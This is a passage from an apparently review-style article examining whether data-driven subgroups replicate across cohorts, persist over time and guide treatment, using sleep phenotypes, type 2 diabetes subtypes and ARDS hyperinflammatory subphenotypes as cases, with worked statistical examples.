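Subgroups with the same names can differ in size between samples. *Cardiovascular risks and sociodemographic correlates of multidimensional sleep phenotypes* reports the same four classes in two samples of US adults: good sleepers, dissatisfied or inefficient sleepers, nappers and irregular sleepers. Good sleepers were the largest class in both, at 63% and 51%. Irregular sleepers made up 15% of one sample and 4% of the other.

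The nappers differed most between the two samples. In one, they napped but otherwise slept efficiently and for a suitable length of time. In the other, their sleep was short or long, inefficient and unsatisfying. A doctor might reasonably ignore the naps of the first group and investigate the sleep of the second. Finding "nappers" in both samples therefore does not count as a replication.

Finer subgroups can also be unstable within a single cohort. *Multidimensional sleep profiles via machine learning and risk of dementia* describes three profiles in 2,667 older men who wore movement sensors: active healthy sleepers (64%), fragmented poor sleepers (14%) and men who napped long and often (22%). The mean ARI in the stability test was 0.58. The researchers rate this as moderate to good, but the widely quoted scale attributed to Steinley would class it as poor. If the three groups were equally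 large, an ARI of 0.58 would mean about 16% of the men switched groups. This ARI isn't directly comparable with the 0.89 for GLOBEM, because an ARI depends heavily on the number of groups and on how much of the sample the researchers leave out.

Broad groups are more likely to recur in these comparisons. In the two-sample dementia study, more than half of the people had at most one sleep problem, and the number of people fell as the number of problems rose. Clustering will tend to split each cohort with this pattern into a large group with few problems and a small group with many, whether or not poor sleepers are a distinct type. A short-sleep and a longer-sleep group in GLOBEM would very likely recur for the same reason.

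Finer groups depend on details that vary more between cohorts, such as whether long sleepers also nap or whether late sleepers are irregular, so finding the same groups again would be more informative. It is also harder, because each group has fewer people and small changes in the questions or sensors can move the boundaries between groups. Minimum cluster sizes add a bias, because researchers discard many of the smallest groups before anyone can look for them in other cohorts.

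The nine British profiles show that relatively fine-grained groups can recur under favourable conditions. Vidil and colleagues calculated the same 36 measures with the same software in both cohorts, and UK Biobank was large enough that its smallest group, 3.4% of the sample, had 1,746 members. The same percentage of the 147 students who first joined GLOBEM in 2020 or 2021 would be five people.

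## Do people stay in their subgroup, and does membership help a clinician?

A subgroup can recur in every cohort even if its members don't stay in it. A counselling service that offers a student a year-long sleep programme needs to know whether she will still be a short sleeper in spring. The service can't learn this from finding short sleepers in next year's cohort.

Suppose a university measures the same 100 students in two years and finds 50 short and 50 long sleepers each time, with the same average sleep in each group:

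| | Short in year 2 | Long in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Short in year 1** | 30 | 20 |
| **Long in year 1** | 20 | 30 |

The subgroups look identical in both years, yet 40 of the 100 students have switched subgroups, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two years is only 0.03. Dividing each row by its total gives a transition matrix, in which a short sleeper has a 0.6 chance of staying one and a 0.4 chance of becoming a long sleeper.

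A stay rate is hard to interpret without the size of the group. With two equal groups, assigning labels at random each year would give a stay rate of 0.5, so a rate of 0.6 shows little persistence. If 90% of students were long sleepers every year, random labels would give long sleepers a stay rate of 0.9.

### Real moves and measurement errors

Some apparent moves are classification errors. Suppose nobody's sleep changes, but each year's label is right only 90% of the time. A student gets the same label twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so 18% of students seem to move.

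Latent transition analysis tries to separate real moves from such errors. It extends the latent class model, with its hidden classes, to repeated surveys. For two surveys, the model is

P(y₁, y₂) = Σⱼ Σₖ P(c₁ = j) × P(c₂ = k | c₁ = j) × P(y₁ | c₁ = j) × P(y₂ | c₂ = k),

where y₁ and y₂ are a person's answers and c₁ and c₂ her classes. The first factor is the size of each class at the start and the second is the transition matrix. The last two are the probabilities of each set of answers in each class, which the tutorial *Piecewise modeling for longitudinal psychological research* calls the measurement part of the model. Software looks for the values that make everyone's actual answers most likely.

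In the example with 90% accuracy, if a share s of people stay in their subgroup, their two labels would match in 0.82s + 0.18(1 - s) of cases. If 74% of labels match, s is 0.875, so 12.5% of people moved, about half the 26% who appeared to.

The method also needs measurement invariance between the surveys, or a person could change class without changing her sleep. Researchers don't always follow the result when they test for it. *A latent transition analysis of bullying and victimization*, a study of Chinese primary school pupils, kept the assumption of identical classes after a test had rejected it, partly because the class profiles looked very similar, which is a fair reason. The study also kept it because identical classes make the transitions easier to interpret, but that isn't evidence that the classes were identical.

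The correction also assumes that distinct classes exist. If sleep varies continuously, a student near the dividing line has no true class to recover, and a small real change in her sleep can move her across it.

### Thirteen sleep patterns in 33,152 ring wearers

Katori, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The 103,200-arm acceleration dataset in the UK Biobank*, calculated 21 sleep measures for 91,765 people from up to seven days of wrist-sensor data. They used a method called UMAP to draw a map on which people with similar sleep are close together, then clustered the dense areas of the map into 16 sleep phenotypes. Seven of these resembled insomnia. A week of data can't show whether someone with an insomnia-like week would have another one a month later.

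The TemPredict study, which collected data from Oura smart ring wearers, followed people for much longer. Its sleep analysis used 4.7 million nights from 33,152 people between January and October 2020. The researchers split each person's record into periods of three to six nights, about 23 per person, and adapted Katori and colleagues' method to classify each period instead of each person. They described 13 sleep phenotypes, one close to the recommended eight hours of unbroken sleep and 12 alternatives.

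Some of the 13 sleep phenotypes are divisions the researchers chose rather than naturally separate kinds of sleep. The map had five clusters, and the largest held 85% of the periods, those with exactly one long stretch of sleep every night. Sleep varied gradually across this cluster, so the researchers kept its centre as the recommended phenotype and cut its edge into six wedges of 60 degrees, noting that other divisions were possible. The smaller clusters held periods with at least one very short or broken night. One such night in six could therefore move a person to another phenotype, so people were bound to change phenotype fairly often.

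A period of recommended sleep was followed by another in 80% of cases, but recommended sleep also followed most of the other sleep patterns in 43% to 82% of cases. A rough calculation from these transition probabilities suggests that about 76% of all periods were of the recommended type, so knowing that someone slept that way last week hardly changes the forecast for this week.

People in one of the six wedges were in the same wedge the next time in only 5% to 13% of cases. That is still several times the average wearer's chance of being in that wedge, because each wedge held only about 1.5% of all periods. Most people seem to sleep in the ordinary way most of the time, and when they don't, the way their sleep differs seems partly specific to them.

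### Do the moves contain more information than the labels?

The TemPredict researchers also compared the information gain from phenotypes and transitions. Information gain is the drop in uncertainty (entropy) about whether someone has a condition once their phenotype or transition is known. Transitions had 2.0 times the information gain of phenotypes for sleep apnoea, 2.1 times for diabetes, 3.4 times for covid-19, 5.2 times for flu and 10.0 times for fever.

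These ratios probably exaggerate the value of following the order of events, because a transition consists of two phenotypes and so contains at least as much information as either one. If two periods provided separate, equally weak evidence of diabetes, the pair would contain about twice as much information as either period, even if nobody knew which came first. This effect alone could explain the ratios for sleep apnoea and diabetes.

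Another problem is that chance differences make a classification look more informative the more categories it has, and 13 phenotypes allow 13 × 13 = 169 transitions. When there is no real link with health, the expected information gain is roughly proportional to the number of categories minus one, so transitions could appear to contain up to 168/12 = 14 times as much information as phenotypes. The researchers describe no correction for this effect, which matters most in small samples, such as the 147 people with covid-19 and the 272 with fever.

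A fairer test would compare the transitions with a model that uses both phenotypes but ignores their order, and would evaluate the two approaches on people left out of the analysis. Transitions may still perform better, because illness plausibly disrupts sleep in a particular sequence.

### Four kinds of sleeper, ten years apart

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ten-Year Stability of an Insomnia Sleeper Phenotype*, found much more stability with questionnaires. They applied latent transition analysis to sleep reports that 3,683 adults gave in 2004–2006 and again in 2013–2017 as part of MIDUS, a long-running US study of midlife. The same four classes fitted both surveys.

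| Class | Share, first survey | Share, second survey | Stayed in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sleepers | 44% | 33% | 68% |
| Insomnia sleepers | 25% | 27% | 92% |
| Weekend catch-up sleepers | 18% | 5% | 27% |
| Nappers | 13% | 35% | 97% |

Lee and colleagues report that 77% of people stayed in the same class. Weighting the four classes' stay rates by class size gives only 70%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Both figures are far above the 27% expected if the second survey's labels were randomly shuffled among people.

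The single percentage covers very different kinds of class. Weekend catch-up sleep seems to belong to a stage of life, since about half of the people in that class had become nappers by the second survey, when the average participant was 63. Lee and colleagues suggest that varying work schedules become less common with age. Insomnia seems more like a trait, although people in that class could have slept well for several years between the two surveys.

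Part of the difference from the ring data comes from how sleep was measured. The questionnaire asked about people's usual sleep, so each answer averages over many weeks, whereas a ring period covers less than a week. The stay rates in MIDUS may also be slightly higher than in the wider population, because people who dropped out were older and had more chronic illnesses.

The health results are more consistent with a state than a trait, because current sleep seems to matter more than sleep ten years earlier. Compared with people who slept well in both surveys, those who were insomnia sleepers in both were 95% more likely to report depressive symptoms in the second, and those who became insomnia sleepers between surveys were 89% more likely. People who went from insomnia to good sleep had no visible excess risk, but there were so few of them that their risk could have been anywhere from 66%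 lower to 138% higher. The second survey also recorded sleep and mood at the same time, so depression may have caused the poor sleep.

A clinician can record a trait once, but has to measure a state again before each decision. The ring data suggest that a person's phenotype falls between the two. A single week's phenotype describes her poorly, but the share of her weeks with broken sleep may describe her well. Someone who sleeps badly in 40% of weeks differs from someone who does so in 5%, even if both slept well last week.

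### Three tests of usefulness

Even a permanent subgroup can be useless to a doctor. Blood group lasts for life but doesn't help anyone choose an antidepressant. Three tests, each harder than the one before, show whether membership could help:

1. Does membership predict a later outcome?
2. Does it predict the outcome better than the continuous measurements from which the researchers cut the subgroups?
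3. Does it predict who benefits from a treatment?

Membership in many subgroups predicts later health. For example, Hoepel and colleagues found a subgroup of poor sleepers in six cohorts, and in all six these people had more depressive symptoms three years later.

Comparing a label with the underlying measurements is a stricter test of the label, because cutting a scale into groups discards information. Students who sleep 4.5 hours and 6.4 hours, for example, both get the same short-sleeper label. If risk rises linearly with a normally distributed measurement, splitting the measurement at its average keeps only 2/π, or about 64%, of the variation in risk that it explained. A label can predict better than a straight-line model if risk jumps at the boundary between groups, so a label that does predict better is also some evidence that the groups are real.

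Predicting benefit is a different task from predicting outcomes. In this invented example, the figures are the shares of students whose mood improves:

| | Usual care | Sleep programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Short sleepers** | 30% | 50% |
| **Long sleepers** | 60% | 80% |

Membership predicts the outcome well, since long sleepers do much better with or without the programme. But the programme helps 20 more students in every 100 in both groups, so membership gives a counsellor no reason to treat them differently. She would have a reason if there were an interaction, meaning that the benefit differed between the groups. Interactions are hard to find because, with two equal subgroups, estimating the difference between their benefits takes about four times as many people as estimating the average benefit with the same precision.

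### Clusters formed with the outcome in view

When researchers use an outcome to form clusters, the clusters can differ in that outcome within the same cohort without predicting it in new people. Suppose a researcher has 100 students, 45 of whom have depression, and 20 measurements unrelated to mood, such as digits of their phone and student numbers. She splits the students in half on each measurement and keeps the split with the largest difference in depression rate. That difference will typically be about 20 percentage points. Among new students, the same split will show no difference on average.

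Soley and colleagues trained AttentiveGRUAE, a neural network, on depression labels. A neural network can search far more than 20 combinations, so the AttentiveGRUAE subgroups need to be tested on new people. Retraining the network on the new cohort's outcomes would recreate the problem.

The comparison with continuous measurements needs the same fresh cohort, because a regression model can overfit too.

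### Diabetes clusters against four simple measurements

In 2018, Ahlqvist and colleagues proposed five subtypes of adult-onset diabetes from data on Swedish patients. One consisted of everyone with antibodies typical of autoimmune diabetes. They divided the other patients by k-means clustering on age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) and estimates of insulin secretion and insulin resistance. This gave four subtypes of type 2 diabetes: severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related.

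These subtypes pass the first test. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) describes several later studies that found the subtypes differ in their risk of complications. Insulin-resistant patients may have the highest risk of kidney disease, and insulin-deficient patients the highest risk of eye disease.

*Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (Dennis, Shields and colleagues, 2019) repeated the clustering in ADOPT, a trial of three drugs in newly diagnosed patients, and compared the subtypes with simple measurements. The clusters explained 8% of the variation in how blood sugar changed after the first year, while age at diagnosis alone explained 9%.

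For chronic kidney disease, the clusters had a C-statistic (a version of the AUC for the time until an event) of 0.58, compared with 0.90 for kidney function at the start. This second comparison is less fair because kidney function wasn't among the measurements used for clustering, and the outcome was kidney function itself falling below a threshold.

The clusters did respond differently to drugs. Insulin-resistant patients did best on thiazolidinediones, and patients with age-related diabetes did best on sulfonylureas. Dennis and colleagues therefore tested whether choosing a drug by cluster would work in a second trial, RECORD. They used the ADOPT results to predict each RECORD patient's blood sugar over three years on each drug, once from the patient's cluster and once from sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c.

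RECORD assigned drugs at random, so some patients happened to receive a drug predicted to be best or nearly best for them, and others did not. The first group's HbA1c was 1.8 mmol/mol lower than the second's when the predictions were based on the clusters, and 3.9 mmol/mol lower when they were based on the four measurements. The clusters therefore had some value for choosing treatment, but the measurements had about twice as much and needed no insulin test.

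Dennis and colleagues also labelled the ADOPT patients twice, once using the Swedish cluster centres and once by clustering them afresh. The two sets of clusters had similar enough profiles to be given the same names, but only 58% of patients were in the same cluster both times. Patients labelled "insulin-resistant" in two studies can therefore be rather different.

### How the diabetes debate stands in 2026

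Mori and colleagues report that researchers have tried to replicate the subtypes in at least 43 studies. Only 18 of these let the number of clusters vary, and 7 of the 18 found the original four. Some of the studies that failed to replicate the subtypes lacked the insulin measurements, so they are weak evidence against them. More worrying, Aoki and colleagues simulated patients with realistic correlations between the measurements but no subgroups, and k-means still produced the four subtypes. The correlations came from patients with long-standing diabetes and heart disease, so data from newly diagnosed patients might give a different result.

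An individual patient's label can also depend on a small difference in measurements or change over time. Mori and colleagues describe two women whose clustering measurements differ only in BMI. The woman with a BMI of 30.0 is labelled as having age-related diabetes, and the woman with a BMI of 30.5 as having obesity-related diabetes. In a German study, almost a quarter of patients changed subtype within five years of diagnosis. Treatment can cause such changes because drugs lower HbA1c and some also reduce weight, so a drug chosen for a patient's subtype can move her out of that subtype if it works.

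One randomised trial has directly tested whether the subtypes need different drugs. Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized open-label trial of semaglutide and dapagliflozin*, treated 239 patients with features of the insulin-deficient or insulin-resistant subtype for six months. Semaglutide lowered HbA1c more than dapagliflozin did, by 8.6 mmol/mol in the insulin-deficient group and 7.8 mmol/mol in the insulin-resistant group.

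The difference of 0.8 was not statistically significant. Its margin of error was almost 4, by a rough calculation from the trial's overall confidence interval, so semaglutide's advantage could still differ moderately between the groups. But semaglutide was clearly better in both, so the subtype would not have changed the choice of drug for blood sugar alone. Starting HbA1c did predict how much more semaglutide would help.

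Supporters of the subtypes reply that the trial's entry rules made its two groups unusually similar, with an average HbA1c of 57.5 and 53.4 mmol/mol. The trial also measured blood sugar, whereas supporters expect the main advantage to be fewer heart and kidney complications, which take years to develop. Ahlqvist and colleagues add that they chose measurements that reflect the causes of diabetes, and that the subtypes offer "a more holistic view" than separate prediction models. Genetic studies give some support to the claim about causes. Inherited risk of poor insulin secretion is associated with the other subtypes but not with the insulin-resistant one. A single label is also easier to explain to a patient than a dozen risk scores.

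Dennis and others developed a model that uses nine routine measurements to choose between five classes of drug. In British primary care records, patients whose drug matched the model's advice had an HbA1c 5.0 to 5.3 mmol/mol lower than other patients. In trial data, the difference was 1.9 to 2.4 mmol/mol. Nobody has yet randomised clinics to use the model or not, so its benefit in practice is also unproven. But the evidence clearly favours the measurements over the subtypes for choosing a drug to lower blood sugar. The subtypes may still be useful for studying why people develop diabetes.

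### Two kinds of lung failure

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is sudden lung failure caused by inflammation, often after pneumonia or sepsis. Researchers have repeatedly found two subgroups of patients. Hyperinflammatory patients have higher levels of inflammatory proteins in their blood, more acidic blood and more organ failure than hypoinflammatory patients. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that in the first two trials analysed for these subgroups, 44% and 51% of hyperinflammatory patients died within 90 days, compared with 23% and 19% of hypoinflammatory patients. *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts* reports similar subgroups in new analyses of two observational cohorts.

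Reddy, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)*, classified new patients in British and Irish intensive care units with a fixed rule, a logistic regression from earlier research that uses three blood measurements. A machine near the bed provided the two slowest measurements in about an hour. The rule classified 18% of 490 patients as hyperinflammatory. Within 60 days, 51% of these patients died, compared with 28% of the others.

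The label also added to what doctors already knew. After adjustment for age, sex, hospital, lung function and a standard severity score, the odds of death were still 2.3 times as high in the hyperinflammatory group. It is less clear whether the label is better than the measurements behind it, because the rule calculates a probability for each patient and then reduces it to one of two labels.

The label also depends on the equipment. When Reddy and colleagues measured the samples with a different laboratory device, they found lower levels of one protein and classified fewer patients as hyperinflammatory. Changing the device can therefore move patients between subgroups, as a new sleep algorithm could for people with a wearable.

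The rule can also classify a larger share of patients as hyperinflammatory in another population. *Biological subphenotypes in patients hospitalized with suspected infection in Thailand* applied the ARDS subgroups to 585 patients with infections, many of whom had sepsis. It classified 61% as hyperinflammatory, including 78% of those with organ dysfunction. Membership still predicted death within 28 days (22% of hyperinflammatory patients died, against 4% of the others), but a drug meant for a minority would have gone to most of the patients.

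### Does the ARDS label tell a doctor what to prescribe?

Patients rarely change ARDS subgroup in the first few days. *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS* describes a latent transition analysis of two trials in which only 5% of patients changed class between the day of enrolment and day 3. In *Temporal stability of phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome*, Pensier, Fosset and colleagues followed the subgroups for longer, through the course of the illness. According to the review *Corticosteroids in bacterial severe community-acquired pneumonia*, they found that many patients moved between subgroups, and that corticosteroids mainly helped those who remained hyperinflammatory. A patient's subgroup can therefore guide a decision today but perhaps not one next week, and a doctor can't know on the first day who will remain hyperinflammatory.

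The evidence that subgroups predict benefit from treatment is stronger for ARDS than for diabetes. In reanalyses of completed trials, ARDS subgroups responded differently to ventilator settings, fluid volume and simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Subgroups of patients with sepsis also responded differently to activated protein C. The evidence on corticosteroids points to benefit in hyperinflammatory patients and possible harm in the others (odds ratio 1.46 in *ARDS and corticosteroids*). Some of the corticosteroid evidence comes from observational data that researchers analysed as if they were a trial, so doctors' reasons for giving the drug could have distorted the result.

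Reanalyses of randomised trials avoid that problem, but they let researchers examine many treatments, trials and outcomes, and the differences that reach statistical significance attract the most attention. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence for different treatment effects is retrospective, but argue that it makes the subgroups "clinically meaningful and actionable". The large difference in mortality justifies "clinically meaningful", but "actionable" is premature. Shao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, conclude that the evidence doesn't support a general rule for prescribing by subgroup and that randomised trials have to come first.

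The bedside test makes such a trial feasible. Doctors could classify patients within an hour or so, randomise them to a drug or placebo within each subgroup, and start treatment before many of them change groups. The trial would have to be large, because fewer than one in five patients like those in PHIND would be hyperinflammatory. Finding 500 hyperinflammatory patients would mean testing almost 2,800 people.
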